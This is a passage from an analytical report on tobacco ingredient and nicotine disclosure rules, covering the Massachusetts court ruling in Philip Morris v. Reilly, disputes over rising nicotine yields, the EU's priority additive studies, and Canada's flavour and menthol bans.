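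He was willing to weigh public health against this loss, and called the state's interest significant and perhaps compelling. He objected to the word "could" in the statute, which let the state destroy a valuable secret on the mere possibility of a benefit. He also doubted that full lists would help smokers much, since the dangerous ingredients might be buried in the middle or at the end. He wrote that he might have reconsidered if the state had shown that its rule was tailored to health and was the best way to protect it.

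The remaining argument for the law was that nobody forced the companies to disclose anything, because they could stop selling in Massachusetts. Torruella answered with the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. In *Monsanto* the government had offered real benefits, including a registration, payment from rivals who used the data, and a period of exclusive use for new ingredients. The Supreme Court had later held that permission to build on one's own land was not such a benefit. Torruella thought that selling a legal product was more like building on one's own land, so Massachusetts could not require companies to give up their trade secrets in exchange for permission to sell.

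This last step is the weakest part of his opinion. A pesticide is also a legal product once the government has registered it, and Monsanto had to choose between handing over its data and losing the market, much as the cigarette makers did. The main difference is that the pesticide law ran a licensing system and gave companies something in return. On that reasoning, a regulator that licenses products is better placed to demand their secrets than one that merely allows their sale. The FDA has been closer to a licensing regulator since 2009, because a new cigarette needs its permission.

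### The concurrence and the dissent

Judge Selya agreed that the Act was invalid but thought his colleague's analysis was longer than necessary. He read *Monsanto* to mean that a reasonable expectation of secrecy settles the question, so a court need not weigh public health. He was also willing to treat publishing a trade secret as an automatic taking, like the government occupying someone's land, because the value of both secrets and land lies in the right to keep others out. Massachusetts could still pursue its goals, but it would have to pay the companies if it enforced the Act as written.

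Torruella worried that Selya's rule would endanger many existing statutes. A federal law on toxic chemicals, for example, lets the EPA disclose confidential business information when necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. Selya replied that companies that submit data under such a law have fair warning that it may be disclosed, and so have no expectation of secrecy. But a company could presumably sue before it submitted anything, as the cigarette makers had, and Selya's rule gives a court no way to weigh the danger to the public against the company's interest in secrecy.

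Judge Lipez dissented, though he accepted the three-part test and agreed that publishing an entire ranked list would almost certainly be a taking. But the companies had challenged the Act on its face, before the state had published any ingredients, and such a challenge succeeds only if no application of the law would be valid. The Act let the department publish "information" from the lists, which might mean naming one harmful additive in one brand. The companies had not claimed that a rival could recreate a cigarette from that.

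Lipez also thought the regulations protected the companies well enough, since they kept the lists confidential, required notice and let a company stop publication by suing. For the same reasons he rejected the claim that the Act denied due process. Torruella answered that this confidentiality lasted only until the department decided that publication "could" help. By then a company that had submitted its list could no longer challenge the standard as too low.

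Lipez seems to have had the stronger argument. The regulations let a company sue over a particular disclosure by arguing that it would reveal a trade secret, and that right would mean little if the company lost it by filing the report. His approach would have let Massachusetts collect the lists and start with a narrow disclosure. A judge could then have weighed the case for disclosing a specific additive against the company's interest in keeping it secret. Instead, the court ruled on the broadest disclosure the Act allowed.

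Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002) summarises the lead opinion as the view of "the Court", but Selya agreed only with its result and Lipez dissented. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) counted the votes more carefully, noting that the lead opinion and the dissent agreed on the three-part test. Two judges struck down the Act, and a different pair held that a court should weigh the public interest. The case still matters. Syfert, a citation tracker, lists two federal decisions from 2026 that rely on it, one of them by the First Circuit. The AI company xAI has also brought its own takings claim against California's training data law.

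The companies also won an injunction that they might not have received if the state had objected. When the government takes property for a lawful public purpose, the owner can normally claim compensation but cannot stop the taking. Torruella acknowledged this in a footnote but let the injunction stand because Massachusetts had not raised the point on appeal. If it had, the dispute might have turned to compensation. That might not have helped the state, since the owner of Marlboro could have claimed a very large sum.

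### What a state could still require

Wolf and Barzilay (2003), in *Court Rejects State Law Compelling Ingredient Disclosure*, told readers of the Washington Legal Foundation that the First Circuit had held the law invalid because it took the companies' trade secrets. That is accurate, but the opinions left room for other laws. Torruella suggested that if a state found that certain additives presented a health risk, disclosing which products contained them might count as fair information. Lipez would have upheld such a rule. Selya did not discuss one, but his approach would probably be less favorable to it, because the presence of one additive in one brand may itself be a secret.

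Two states already had narrower laws. Minnesota required companies to report whether their products contained ammonia, arsenic, cadmium, formaldehyde or lead, and made the reports public. Texas required ranked ingredient lists for each brand, as Massachusetts did, but prohibited their publication if federal or state law would treat them as trade secrets. The companies complied with both laws and never challenged either. Torruella took this as a sign that Massachusetts could have reached its goals with a narrower law.

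The Minnesota example is weaker than it looks because most of the substances on its list are constituents, such as cadmium from the soil, and reveal little about anyone's recipe. Only ammonia is well known as something companies add on purpose. This probably explains why the industry tolerated the law. A public list of the sugars, cocoa and menthol in each brand would have been a harder test.

Texas collected almost exactly what Massachusetts wanted for its research while keeping trade secrets from the public, but Torruella cited nothing that Texas had done with the lists. He noted only a lack of evidence that laws like Texas's would fail to serve Massachusetts's aims. Although nobody had shown that milder rules worked, this put the burden on Massachusetts to prove that they did not.

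Massachusetts seems not to have tried either model. The ingredient clause was still in its code in November 2024, but the regulation implementing the law no longer mentions ingredients. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Cigarette and Smokeless Tobacco Products*, as printed in 2018, defines an annual report as a report on nicotine only. A Texas-style rule would have given the department's scientists the brand-level lists in confidence, with little legal risk.

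### The nicotine reports

Five days after the trial judge suspended the ingredient reports in December 1997, four cigarette manufacturers filed their first nicotine reports. The reports covered 85 varieties from the biggest brand families. The judges did not explain why the companies accepted this half of the Act, but a likely reason is that nicotine in smoke is hard to keep secret, since a rival can buy a pack and measure it.

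The Act required ratings that would "accurately predict nicotine intake for average consumers", so the department had to replace the federal smoking-machine test. That test measured nicotine yield, the amount of nicotine in the smoke drawn by the machine. The federal machine took a 35-millilitre puff once a minute and left open the tiny ventilation holes in the filter. These holes dilute the smoke with air, but smokers tend to cover them with their lips and fingers. Massachusetts had the machine take a 45-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, with half of the holes blocked.

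In its first report, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health put nicotine yields at about twice those measured by the federal method. One GPC ultra-light menthol cigarette yielded 1.14 milligrams, compared with 0.4 under the federal method. The unburned tobacco in ultra-lights contained an average of 10.94 milligrams of nicotine per cigarette, compared with 12.19 in full-flavour cigarettes. The lighter types had many more ventilation holes, and 87% of the smokers of ventilated cigarettes in a state survey did not know about the holes.

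The department gave smokers broad ratings as well as exact figures because it did not want to suggest that a machine could measure how much nicotine a particular person would inhale. Anything above 1.2 milligrams counted as high. Of the 85 varieties, 72 rated high, 13 moderate and none low, and 38 of those rated high were medium, light or ultra-light. Since most varieties got the same rating, the ratings were almost no help in choosing between them. But they were an effective warning against switching to lights to avoid nicotine, years before the 2006 court ruling on light cigarettes. FDA later withheld its brand figures for fear of misleading people. The Massachusetts ratings show one way a regulator can publish such data without encouraging smokers to rank brands by safety.

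The companies raised technical objections but filed anyway. R.J. Reynolds warned that the extra smoke might overload the pad that collects it, which would make the test understate the nicotine. For the biggest brands, companies had to report the nicotine in the tobacco, the ventilation, and the acidity of the smoke, as well as yield. Acidity affects how fast nicotine reaches the smoker, and ammonia compounds alter it. A regulator can therefore learn something about what an additive does without knowing that the maker used it.

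The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's 2006 report *Changes in Nicotine Yield* said the nicotine ratings had not been made public since 1998. The companies had kept filing them throughout. The statute calls the ratings public records, but researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health had to file a freedom-of-information request to get them, Harvard Medical School reported. Two of those researchers had once run the state's tobacco programme, which had since lost most of its funding.

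### The dispute over rising nicotine

The department's 2006 analysis followed 116 varieties from three companies. Their average yield rose 9.9%, from 1.72 milligrams in 1998 to 1.89 in 2004. Yields rose in 92 varieties, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 12. The yield of one kind of Doral Lights rose 36%. The department also announced that the nicotine in the unburned tobacco had risen 16.6%, though the averages it printed, 12.9 and 14.3 milligrams, give a rise of only about 11%.

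Connolly, Alpert and colleagues (2007), in *Trends in nicotine yield in smoke and its relationship with design characteristics*, studied the same filings in more depth. They used the reports for 1997 to 2005, along with the data on ventilation, nicotine in the tobacco and puffs per cigarette. Using a regression that accounted for differences between brands, they estimated that nicotine yield rose by 0.019 milligrams (1.1%) a year, or about 0.15 milligrams over the period. Yield rose in menthol and non-menthol cigarettes, and in full-flavour and lighter ones. Cigarettes with more nicotine in the tobacco and more puffs had higher yields, and both features increased over the period, so Connolly and colleagues concluded that the rise in yield came from the design of the cigarettes.

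CSP Daily News reported that Philip Morris had already criticized the state's analysis for leaving out the reports for 1997 and 2005. The company put the average nicotine for 18 varieties of Marlboro at 1.86 milligrams in 1997 and 1.90 in 2005. Weighted by sales, the average fell from 1.85 to 1.76. The company attributed the yearly changes to normal variation in growing tobacco and making cigarettes. It also pointed out that machine tests do not measure how much nicotine reaches a smoker's lungs, and quoted the department's own earlier statement that no number can represent what any given smoker receives. The company was right on this point. The department had written that the average smoker was inhaling 10% more nicotine, which its data could not show.

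The estimated rise depends on the starting year. Connolly and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.019 milligrams a year starting from 1997, and 0.029 starting from 1998. Both estimates are positive, so the company's complaint weakens the state's figure but doesn't remove the trend across the industry.

The company had a better case on Marlboro, where even Michael Siegel, an anti-smoking campaigner, took its side. He argued in The Rest of the Story's *Paper Shows No Increase in Marlboro Nicotine Yields from 1997-2006* (2007) that the Harvard researchers had fitted a straight line to a curve. Their own chart showed an average yield of about 1.85 milligrams in both 1997 and 2006. The yield had climbed until 2003 and then fallen about twice as fast. A straight line through these points slopes upwards because the climb lasted longer, and the researchers reported an increase of 0.008 milligrams a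 year. According to Reason's *Are Nicotine Levels Rising?*, their earlier estimate for Marlboro, on data up to 2005, had been 0.013.

Siegel's reading is more convincing for this brand, because a product that ends where it began has not become stronger, even if the slope is statistically significant. In *Nicotine Yield of Philip Morris Cigarettes Drops in 2005* (The Rest of the Story, 2006), he had calculated a fall for Marlboro from 1.85 milligrams in 1997 to 1.80 in 2005. One company's filings therefore produced three figures for 2005 (1.76, 1.80 and 1.90), depending on which varieties were included and how much weight each was given. Sales figures would have helped to settle which one mattered. For later years, *Trends in Manufacturer-Reported Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes Sold in the United States* (Kuiper, Coats and colleagues, 2020) combined yields reported to the Federal Trade Commission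 with retail sales, so that more popular cigarettes counted for more.

Another manufacturer suggested that higher yields might even be good for smokers, who could get their nicotine from less smoke and so take in less tar and carbon monoxide (Convenience Store News' *Tobacco Cos. Respond to Nicotine Study*). The idea is not absurd, because smokers do adjust how they smoke to get the nicotine they want. But the firm offered it only as a possibility, and the machine data cannot confirm it. David Hammond, a Canadian researcher quoted by Harvard Medical School, thought the whole dispute was about small differences, since every cigarette tested had ample nicotine to sustain addiction.

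*Recent increases in efficiency in cigarette nicotine delivery* (2014) tested the industry's crop explanation by comparing the nicotine in unburned tobacco with the nicotine in smoke, using four manufacturers' filings from 1997 to 2012. If the weather were responsible, the two should have risen and fallen together. Instead, the cigarettes had become better at getting nicotine into the smoke. Nicotine in the tobacco stayed fairly stable from 1998 to 2012, while the average yield in the smoke went from a low of 1.65 milligrams in 1999 to a high of 1.89 in 2011, according to UMass Medical School (2014).

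This makes natural variation in the leaf a poor explanation for the long-term change, though it does not show that anyone at the companies intended to raise yields. It is also hard to reconcile with earlier research. The department and Connolly and colleagues had both found more nicotine in the tobacco itself, which Connolly and colleagues thought was one cause of the higher yields. Either the nicotine in the tobacco fell back after 2005 or the studies covered different mixes of brands. The case for a change in cigarette design is fairly strong, but it is less clear which part of the design was responsible.

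### Whether the reports changed the cigarettes

The companies knew from 1997 that they would have to report their yields every year, and the average still rose. It is hard to tell whether yields would have risen more without the reports, because the companies sold the same brands across the country, leaving no unreported cigarettes for comparison.

Companies had little reason to hold down nicotine yields. The law set no limit on nicotine and no penalty for a high rating, and the department did not publish the ratings for most of the period. Marlboro's decline began in 2003, three years before the department's analysis drew attention to nicotine, so publicity cannot have started it. In 2011, after the publicity, the industry's average was still 1.89 milligrams, the same as the department had found for its own sample in 2004.

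The reports did make it possible to detect the increase and argue about its cause. A single year's figures would not have shown a trend, and the industry could not dismiss numbers it had supplied itself. In response to the 2006 analysis, Philip Morris posted its full reports for 1997 to 2005 on its website, which gave outsiders more to check than the state had published.

The findings also reached Congress. The Harvard researchers released their paper before journal publication so it would be available for hearings on whether FDA should regulate tobacco. The Rest of the Story complained that campaigners were using minor changes in yield to promote the FDA bill. Congress gave FDA the power to regulate tobacco in 2009. The nicotine figures were one argument among many, and Philip Morris supported FDA regulation anyway, so the reports probably had a modest influence on the law.

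The nicotine reports seem to have done even less for smokers. Announcing the 2014 study, one of its researchers said smokers "have no way of knowing" that they were receiving more nicotine. By then companies had been filing nicotine figures in Massachusetts for sixteen years, under a law that made the figures public records.

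## The European Union's tobacco reports and its list of priority additives

Since 2016, European Union member states have been entitled to ingredient lists with exact quantities for every brand, which are fuller than the ranked lists Massachusetts sought and never got. The law avoids most of the fight over trade secrets. The EU also made tobacco companies study 15 common additives at their own expense, but the resulting reports, about 30,000 pages in all, contained very little that regulators could use.

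### Recipes by brand

Tobacco companies report their recipes under the European Union's *Directive 2014/40/EU* (2014), usually called the Tobacco Products Directive. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so each member state passes its own law to carry it out.

Under Article 5, manufacturers and importers must report every ingredient and its quantity, by brand name and type, in descending order of weight. "Ingredient" includes the tobacco, the paper, the filter, the ink and the glue, whereas the American pooled lists left out the paper and the filter. Companies must explain why they use each ingredient and supply the toxicological data on it, burnt or unburnt, including any addictive effects. They must also submit their market research on what young people and current smokers prefer, and their yearly sales of each brand in each country.

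The first reports, on products already on sale, were due on 20 November 2016. Companies must report a new or modified product before it goes on sale but, unlike in the United States, they do not have to wait for permission to sell an ordinary cigarette.

All the reports go through one electronic portal, the European Union Common Entry Gate (EU-CEG). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/2186* (2015) set a common format so that governments could compare products, find additives that deserved closer study, and decide whether to set maximum levels.

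Member states must then publish the information on a website, taking the need to protect trade secrets "duly into account". Companies mark whatever they consider secret when they file. In Europe publication is the default, whereas Massachusetts had to keep its lists confidential until it could justify publishing an ingredient. The wording seems to let governments reject a company's secrecy claim, but doing so would require someone to read the filing and argue with the company. The EU's AI rules later took a similar approach, with a full file for regulators and a less detailed public version.

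The Dutch public health institute has run a website about tobacco additives since 2012. According to *Website Use and Effects of Online Information About Tobacco Additives*, most other European countries that collected the same kind of information did not publish it.

Article 13 bars companies from putting any of this on the pack. Labels cannot mention additives or their absence, or give figures for tar, nicotine or carbon monoxide. Winston's "No Additives" slogan would be illegal on a European pack, and so would the tar ratings that led Americans to trust light cigarettes. Smokers have to look for the information on a government website, and probably few do.

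### Fifteen additives and a duty to study them

Article 6 required the Commission to list at least 15 additives for closer study. Each had to be among the most commonly used, with some early sign that it made smoking more toxic or addictive, gave a characterising flavour, eased inhalation or nicotine uptake, or formed substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction.

In January 2016 the EU's scientific committee, SCENIHR, proposed 48 substances for the priority list in *Additives used in tobacco products* (2016), including menthol, liquorice and caramel colours. The Commission cut these to the minimum of 15 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/787* (2016): carob bean, cocoa, diacetyl, fenugreek, fig, geraniol, glycerol, guaiacol, guar gum, liquorice, maltol, menthol, propylene glycol, sorbitol and titanium dioxide. The new filings had not yet begun, so the Commission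 used reports filed under an older directive to judge which additives were common.

Companies that used any of the priority additives in cigarettes or roll-your-own tobacco had to run "comprehensive studies" of the possible effects and report by 1 July 2018. Firms using the same additive could share a study, and small firms were exempt if someone else had done one. The scientific committee's successor, SCHEER, advised on suitable methods in *Additives used in tobacco products (Tobacco Additives II)* (2016).

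Twelve manufacturers formed a consortium and submitted 14 reports. They did not submit one on diacetyl, a buttery flavouring, because the four companies that started the consortium said they did not add it. But in 2019, filings from seven of the 12 countries that researchers examined listed it. Presumably another company was using it, and no one submitted a report on it.

A panel of ten outside experts reviewed the reports for the Joint Action on Tobacco Control, a project of the Commission and the member states. The panel and its partner institutes published their findings in two papers. *Review of industry reports on EU priority tobacco additives part A* (Havermans and colleagues, 2022) covers the additives themselves. Each industry report ran to 150 to 200 pages, with more than 2,000 pages of appendices, some with their own appendices. Some annexes cited in the text were missing.

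### Menthol

Menthol was an obvious choice for the list because it is one of the most common tobacco additives and people had long suspected that it helps smokers inhale. The consortium tested it in four ways. Laboratories compared smoke from cigarettes containing different amounts of menthol with smoke from additive-free cigarettes. They also exposed bacteria and hamster cells to the smoke. Volunteers smoked the cigarettes while researchers measured their puffing and the nicotine in their blood. Consumer panels judged whether the cigarettes tasted of anything but tobacco.

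The consortium concluded that menthol did not make smoke more toxic or cigarettes more addictive, and did not help smokers inhale or absorb nicotine. It accepted only that menthol produced a characterising flavour when it made up 1.2% of the tobacco or more. Its panel found no such flavour at 0.6%.

The choice of volunteers undermines the finding on inhalation. All had smoked for at least three years, and the average was 16. Menthol matters most to beginners, who are not yet used to the harshness of smoke, so the study looked for the effect in the people least likely to show it. No company could ethically have recruited teenagers who had never smoked, but it could have used the published evidence. Havermans and colleagues found that the menthol report barely discussed some of the most important papers. In animal experiments, menthol activates a receptor that senses cold and suppresses the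 reaction to irritants. An independent review of the industry's internal documents had found that added menthol dampens the body's warning signs in new smokers, making it easier for them to keep inhaling.

The consortium answered that nobody had published data linking the cooling sensation to deeper inhalation. The reviewers thought depth was the wrong measure, because smoke normally makes new smokers cough or hold back, and menthol lets them breathe as usual.

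The evidence on addiction is more mixed, though most of it suggests that menthol strengthens nicotine's addictive effect. The reviewers cited many studies that found this and a study in rats that found the opposite. The companies argued that no valid method exists for showing that one additive makes a finished cigarette more addictive, and the reviewers agreed that there is no validated test.

That agreement matters a great deal in law. Article 7(9) lets governments prohibit an additive for making tobacco more addictive or toxic only if the increase is "significant or measureable". Nobody can measure the increase in addictiveness, so that power is close to useless against menthol. But Article 7(6) prohibits additives in smoked tobacco that "facilitate inhalation or nicotine uptake", with no threshold. The reviewers concluded that menthol and geraniol, which acts on the same receptor, are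 illegal in any amount. Finland and Germany were already enforcing a complete menthol ban on those grounds.

The flavour tests also had problems. *Review of industry reports on EU priority tobacco additives part B* (Bolling and colleagues, 2022), the companion paper on methods, describes a screening panel of ten smokers aged 18 to 65. Smoking dulls the sense of smell, and flavours are most likely to attract young non-smokers. A cigarette went on to full testing only if six of the ten noticed that it differed from ordinary ones. Independent researchers had reported that the level at which people notice menthol varies from 0.1% to 1%.

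### Guar gum, and tests that favour finding nothing

The argument over menthol was mostly about evidence the companies had left out, but for guar gum their own measurements showed a problem. Guar gum is a thickener made from a bean, and manufacturers use it to bind reconstituted tobacco sheet and to make cigarette paper. In the consortium's tests, cigarettes containing guar gum produced smoke with more formaldehyde and cadmium. Sorbitol, a sugar alcohol that keeps tobacco moist, raised formaldehyde and acrolein. The consortium acknowledged these increases but still concluded that none of the additives was a cause for concern.

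SCHEER had warned against relying on comparisons of cigarettes with and without an additive. Cigarette smoke is already so toxic that a small increase in toxicity is hard to detect. For some kinds of harm, a convincing result would require a very large number of animals, and several countries prohibit animal tests of tobacco products.

The consortium's statistics made a small effect even harder to detect. A difference first had to exceed the normal variation in measurements of a standard research cigarette, taken from 2013 to 2015. Measurements drift over such a long period as laboratories change staff, chemicals and instruments, which widens the range that counts as normal. The consortium widened it again by using a 99.7% interval instead of the customary 95%. A difference outside that range then had to pass three more statistical tests, and the consortium dismissed it if it failed any of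 them. Cadmium rose with guar gum, cocoa, liquorice, propylene glycol and sorbitol, but the consortium accepted only the rise with guar gum.

Some of the data were also noisy. For formaldehyde and related compounds, measurements of the same additive-free control cigarette had a standard deviation of 7–14% in one set of experiments and 33–55% in another. Guar gum and sorbitol were in the second set, which makes the increases the consortium detected there more striking. The laboratories also collected this smoke with the standard ISO machine settings, which have the same weakness as the federal test that Massachusetts replaced in 1997.

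Bolling and colleagues wrote that the statistical approach appeared to favour finding no effect. That description is fair, though it does not prove that anyone intended this. The companies also had a legal argument for testing as they did. Article 6 requires them to study whether an additive "contributes to" the toxicity or addictiveness of the product, and whether it increases either to a significant or measurable degree. The reviewers read these as two separate questions, which would also require companies to study what the additive turns into when it burns. The companies read the second as narrowing the first. The panel consulted legal experts and could not settle which reading was right.

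The reviewers' own conclusions should also be discounted somewhat. They did not fully review the literature for every additive, and for many of the flavourings, such as fig and fenugreek, the concerns they list are mainly things the companies had not tested. The case against menthol is strong and the case against guar gum and sorbitol is reasonable, but nobody knows whether the concerns about several of the others are justified.

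Havermans and colleagues judged the whole procedure "highly resource-intensive" and said it had "delivered little actionable information". They complained that the companies had worked without specifications or guidelines. SCHEER had given advice, however, and the Commission had delayed the start of the list until January 2017 to give governments time to write study protocols. The consortium followed some of the advice and dropped the rest without explanation, which suggests that no government had made it binding. The reviewers wanted an independent body to review the literature instead, and limits on the amount of particular toxicants in smoke. Such limits would also deal with substitution, since a company that may not use one sugar can switch to another carbohydrate that gives off about as much formaldehyde.

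### Gaps in the filings

The ingredient lists have been more useful than the studies, but they are untidy. The most thorough check, *Tobacco products in the European Union Common Entry Gate (EU-CEG)*, analyzes filings from June 2016 to October 2019. It covers only 12 countries because the other 15 had not signed the project's data-sharing agreement. Those 12 had received notifications of 39,170 tobacco products, including 11,242 cigarettes.

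The cigarette filings contained 903,403 ingredient entries, about 80 per product. That is more than the average of 68 additives reported in the Dutch trial, partly because the Directive also counts tobacco and packaging materials as ingredients. About ten entries per cigarette were for priority additives, but the same substance can appear several times in one product, so a typical cigarette does not necessarily contain ten of the 15. Titanium dioxide, which whitens filters and is also used in inks and tipping paper, had 23,847 entries, an average of more than two per cigarette on file.

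Companies often failed to flag priority additives on the form. The researchers checked the flags against the registry numbers that identify each chemical and found that, in ten countries, companies had left about a quarter of the priority additives unflagged, from 16% in Malta to 41% in Lithuania. For 26% of the flagged entries for cigarettes, companies reported that no toxicological data were available, although Article 5 requires them to supply the relevant data. The consortium's reports had been due more than a year before the period ended. Many of these entries may date from before that deadline, but nobody seems to have made the companies update them.

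Greece's figures look plainly wrong. Priority additives made up 2.7% of cigarette ingredients there, compared with between 12% and 16% in the other 11 countries. The same few multinationals supply most of Europe, so faulty Greek filings are a likelier explanation than different cigarettes.

Companies enter the data themselves, and *Menthol and related compounds in waterpipe products* warns that entries can be wrong, incomplete or out of date. The study also shows that regulators can learn more by testing products. Among waterpipe tobaccos registered for the Dutch market, 39% mentioned menthol or mint in the product name or flavour description. Most of the products analysed in the laboratory contained menthol or a similar compound, regardless of the name on the pack.

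Few governments appear to do this kind of checking. The Directive requires independent laboratories to verify the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide figures for cigarettes. *In Europe, tobacco manufacturers should finance chemical analyses of the products*, a summary by the French campaign group Génération Sans Tabac, reports that Joint Action researchers found most European countries were not doing the product tests they should. The Commission's 2021 report on the Directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, described enforcement as rather limited in several member states, and not all of them had the staff or money to keep illegal products off the market.

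The number of people doing the work is hard to establish. For the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40/EU)* (2026), officials asked every member state how much staff time it spent on tobacco control law. Fifteen of the 27 could not give a complete figure, because the work is spread over several ministries and departments. FDA's tobacco centre, by contrast, knows how many employees it has. A second Joint Action began in October 2021, with 36 institutions from 21 countries. *The Joint Action on Tobacco Control* (Straarup, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2022) lists better tools for handling the filings and stronger laboratories among the project's aims, which suggests that many regulators still lacked both five years after the portal opened.

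### What changed in the products

Diacetyl is the best candidate for an additive that companies dropped because of the list. It had to be among the most commonly used additives in the older reports to be listed, but it accounted for only 176 of the 114,362 entries for priority additives in cigarettes in the 2016–2019 filings. By 2021, Dutch data showed that companies rarely added it to cigarettes any more. Giving up a minor flavouring is much cheaper than studying it. But companies may also have had other reasons to drop diacetyl, since workers in popcorn factories who breathed it had developed serious lung disease, and the consortium's founders did not say when they stopped using it. Removing it would do little for smokers, because most of the diacetyl in smoke comes from burning sugars. Companies also continued to use it in other tobacco products and in e-cigarette liquids.

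Menthol use changed because of a ban rather than a report. Article 7 prohibits cigarettes and roll-your-own tobacco with a characterising flavour, but menthol cigarettes were exempt until 20 May 2020 because they had more than 3% of the market. Eleven months after that date, Dutch filings still showed cigarettes containing up to 1.2% menthol, the level at which the consortium's panel had begun to detect a flavour. The filings do not show how many brands came close to that level. Still, a ban on noticeable flavour allows companies to use menthol at levels smokers do not notice, and the harm that worried the reviewers does not depend on anyone tasting it.

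Some governments have closed this gap with national bans. *Tobacco endgame goals and measures in Europe* counts five countries that had fully prohibited menthol in smoked tobacco because it aids inhalation. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* reports that others keep lists of forbidden additives based on the same article, though a government must notify the EU of each change, which takes time. A ban on these grounds does not depend on what companies file, because it applies to the substance rather than its effect in a particular brand.

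Companies show no sign of dropping the additives they use in milligram quantities. The reviewers thought it unlikely that anyone would sell cigarettes without moisteners such as glycerol and propylene glycol. No one seems to have published a study that tracks the quantities of the 15 additives in the same brands from year to year, though the portal makes this possible in principle. For *Circumventing cigarette regulation*, Dutch researchers extracted data on cigarillos every three months from June 2019 to December 2022, with up to 72 items of information on each product. They chose cigarillos because some are essentially cigarettes, yet the flavour ban does not apply to cigarillos.

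The clearest case of reported data leading to a new rule involved sales figures. The Directive lets the Commission extend the flavour ban to an exempt type of product if companies' yearly reports show that its sales have risen by at least 10% in at least five member states. Sales of heated tobacco, which warms the leaf without burning it, rose sharply, and in 2022 the Commission extended the ban to it, with effect from 2023. Companies had to supply the figures, and the law set out in advance which figures would count and what officials could do once sales reached the threshold. The ingredient lists have no comparable trigger. The Commission can set a maximum level for an additive only after at least three member states have prohibited products because of it.

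### The flavour rules in court

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the Directive in three judgments on 4 May 2016. In the first, Poland, which had a large market for menthol cigarettes, challenged the flavour rules. It argued that menthol was a traditional taste, unlike the fruit and sweet flavours that attract the young. The Court held that all characterising flavours similarly make it easier to start smoking, because they cover the harshness of smoke. It also rejected milder measures, such as age limits and more warnings, as less effective. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco brought the second case through the English courts and lost on flavours, warnings and packaging. The third case, brought by an e-cigarette seller, also failed.

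In January 2019 the Court rejected a German tobacco maker's complaint that it was unfair for the phased dates to give menthol four more years than less popular flavours. In 2022 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged the Directive, arguing that the ISO machine test understates what smokers inhale, but the Court upheld the test's use.

In the 2016 case, the tobacco companies challenged the Directive's limits on what they could sell or print, but not its requirement to report recipes. This makes sense, since a company that can mark its own trade secrets has little to gain by suing over that requirement. The judgments therefore do not settle what would happen if a government published a recipe that a company had marked as secret, the question that divided the judges in Massachusetts.

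### The revision in 2026

The Commission announced in its 2021 cancer plan that it would revise the Directive. A call for evidence in 2022 drew 24,359 responses and a public consultation in 2023 more than 17,000, most of them from individual citizens. The Commission published its evaluation of the existing rules on 2 April 2026. By August it was rewriting them, according to Euronews' *Can the EU ban smoking?* (2026). In November the body that vets the Commission's proposals questioned whether the reform had a sound scientific, economic and legal basis, according to El Plural's *La reforma europea del tabaco provoca tensiones al más alto nivel* (2026). A Commission spokesperson has declined to confirm that the proposal will come in December (Clearing the Air's *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*).

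In 2022 the reviewers asked for a revision of the two paragraphs that had caused most of the problems: the ambiguous study requirement in Article 6 and the ban in Article 7(9), which depends on tests nobody has. Even if the Commission agrees, the change will be slow. The Commission proposed the present Directive in 2012, and its rules first applied in 2016.

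## Additive bans in Canada, Brazil and the United States

A cigarette maker can obey every reporting rule described so far without changing its cigarettes. Canada and the United States went beyond reporting in 2009, when their legislatures banned most flavourings in cigarettes, and Brazil's health agency adopted a much wider ban in 2012. Company filings seem to have had little influence on which additives the three countries banned.

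Bans also largely avoid the trade-secret dispute that led a court to strike down the Massachusetts law, because a company that can no longer sell cherry cigarettes can still keep its recipe secret. Tobacco companies have therefore fought bans on other grounds, mainly by disputing who has the power to impose them.

### Canada's reports and its schedule of additives

Canada requires more detail than the United States or the European Union. The Government of Canada's *Tobacco Reporting Regulations* (2000) require companies to describe and diagram the manufacturing steps for each brand, and for papers, filters and tips. Companies must also report what their products contain and how they promote them in shops. An AI rule this broad would cover both the data a developer uses and how it fine-tunes its models.

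In 2009 Canada's Parliament banned most flavour additives in cigarettes and small cigars, and the ban applied in shops from 2010. The law added a schedule of forbidden additives to the Tobacco Act and let the cabinet amend the schedule by order. The schedule defines flavourings using lists that an international food additives committee and an American flavour industry association already kept for food, so officials could ban a flavouring without knowing whether any company used it. Sales figures were probably more useful than ingredient reports, because they showed how quickly flavoured small cigars were becoming popular.

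*The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban*, a research review, describes the best evidence on small cigars, a study by Nguyen and colleagues that used a national survey from 2007 to 2011. Among people aged 15 to 24, the share who had smoked a small cigar in the past 30 days fell by 32% for men and 38% for women. A regression estimated the fall at 22%. Use among older people changed less, and those changes could have been due to chance. The study found no sign that people smoked more cigarettes instead, but its data end about a year after the ban, too early to show whether the effect lasted.

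Companies soon adapted by selling flavoured cigars slightly heavier than 1.4 grams, the weight limit that was part of the law's definition of a small cigar. In 2015 the cabinet extended the ban to most cigars of up to 6 grams but still allowed a few flavours, such as rum and whisky.

### Menthol in Canada

Parliament had exempted menthol in 2009. Nova Scotia banned it in May 2015, and Alberta, New Brunswick, Quebec and Ontario followed. A federal ban covered the remaining provinces in October 2017. Because the provinces acted at different times, researchers could compare sales before and after each ban without relying on a single date.

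*Analysis of Wholesale Cigarette Sales in Canada After Menthol Cigarette Bans* covers all ten provinces. Legal menthol sales had been rising gradually since 2013 and fell to zero after the bans. Total cigarette sales fell by 4.6%, with an uncertainty range of 1.0% to 8.2%. Estimated declines in individual provinces ranged from 1.1% in British Columbia to 14.0% in Saskatchewan, and most were too imprecise to rule out no change.

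The 4.6% figure probably overstates how many people quit. *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban* cites a survey in which 22% of Canadian menthol smokers had stopped smoking after the ban, 59% had switched to ordinary cigarettes and 20% said they still smoked menthol. At that quit rate, quitting alone could explain the fall in sales only if menthol had held about a fifth of the market, and its actual share was much smaller. Some smokers may have cut down, and others may have bought cigarettes outside the legal trade, which wholesale figures do not cover.

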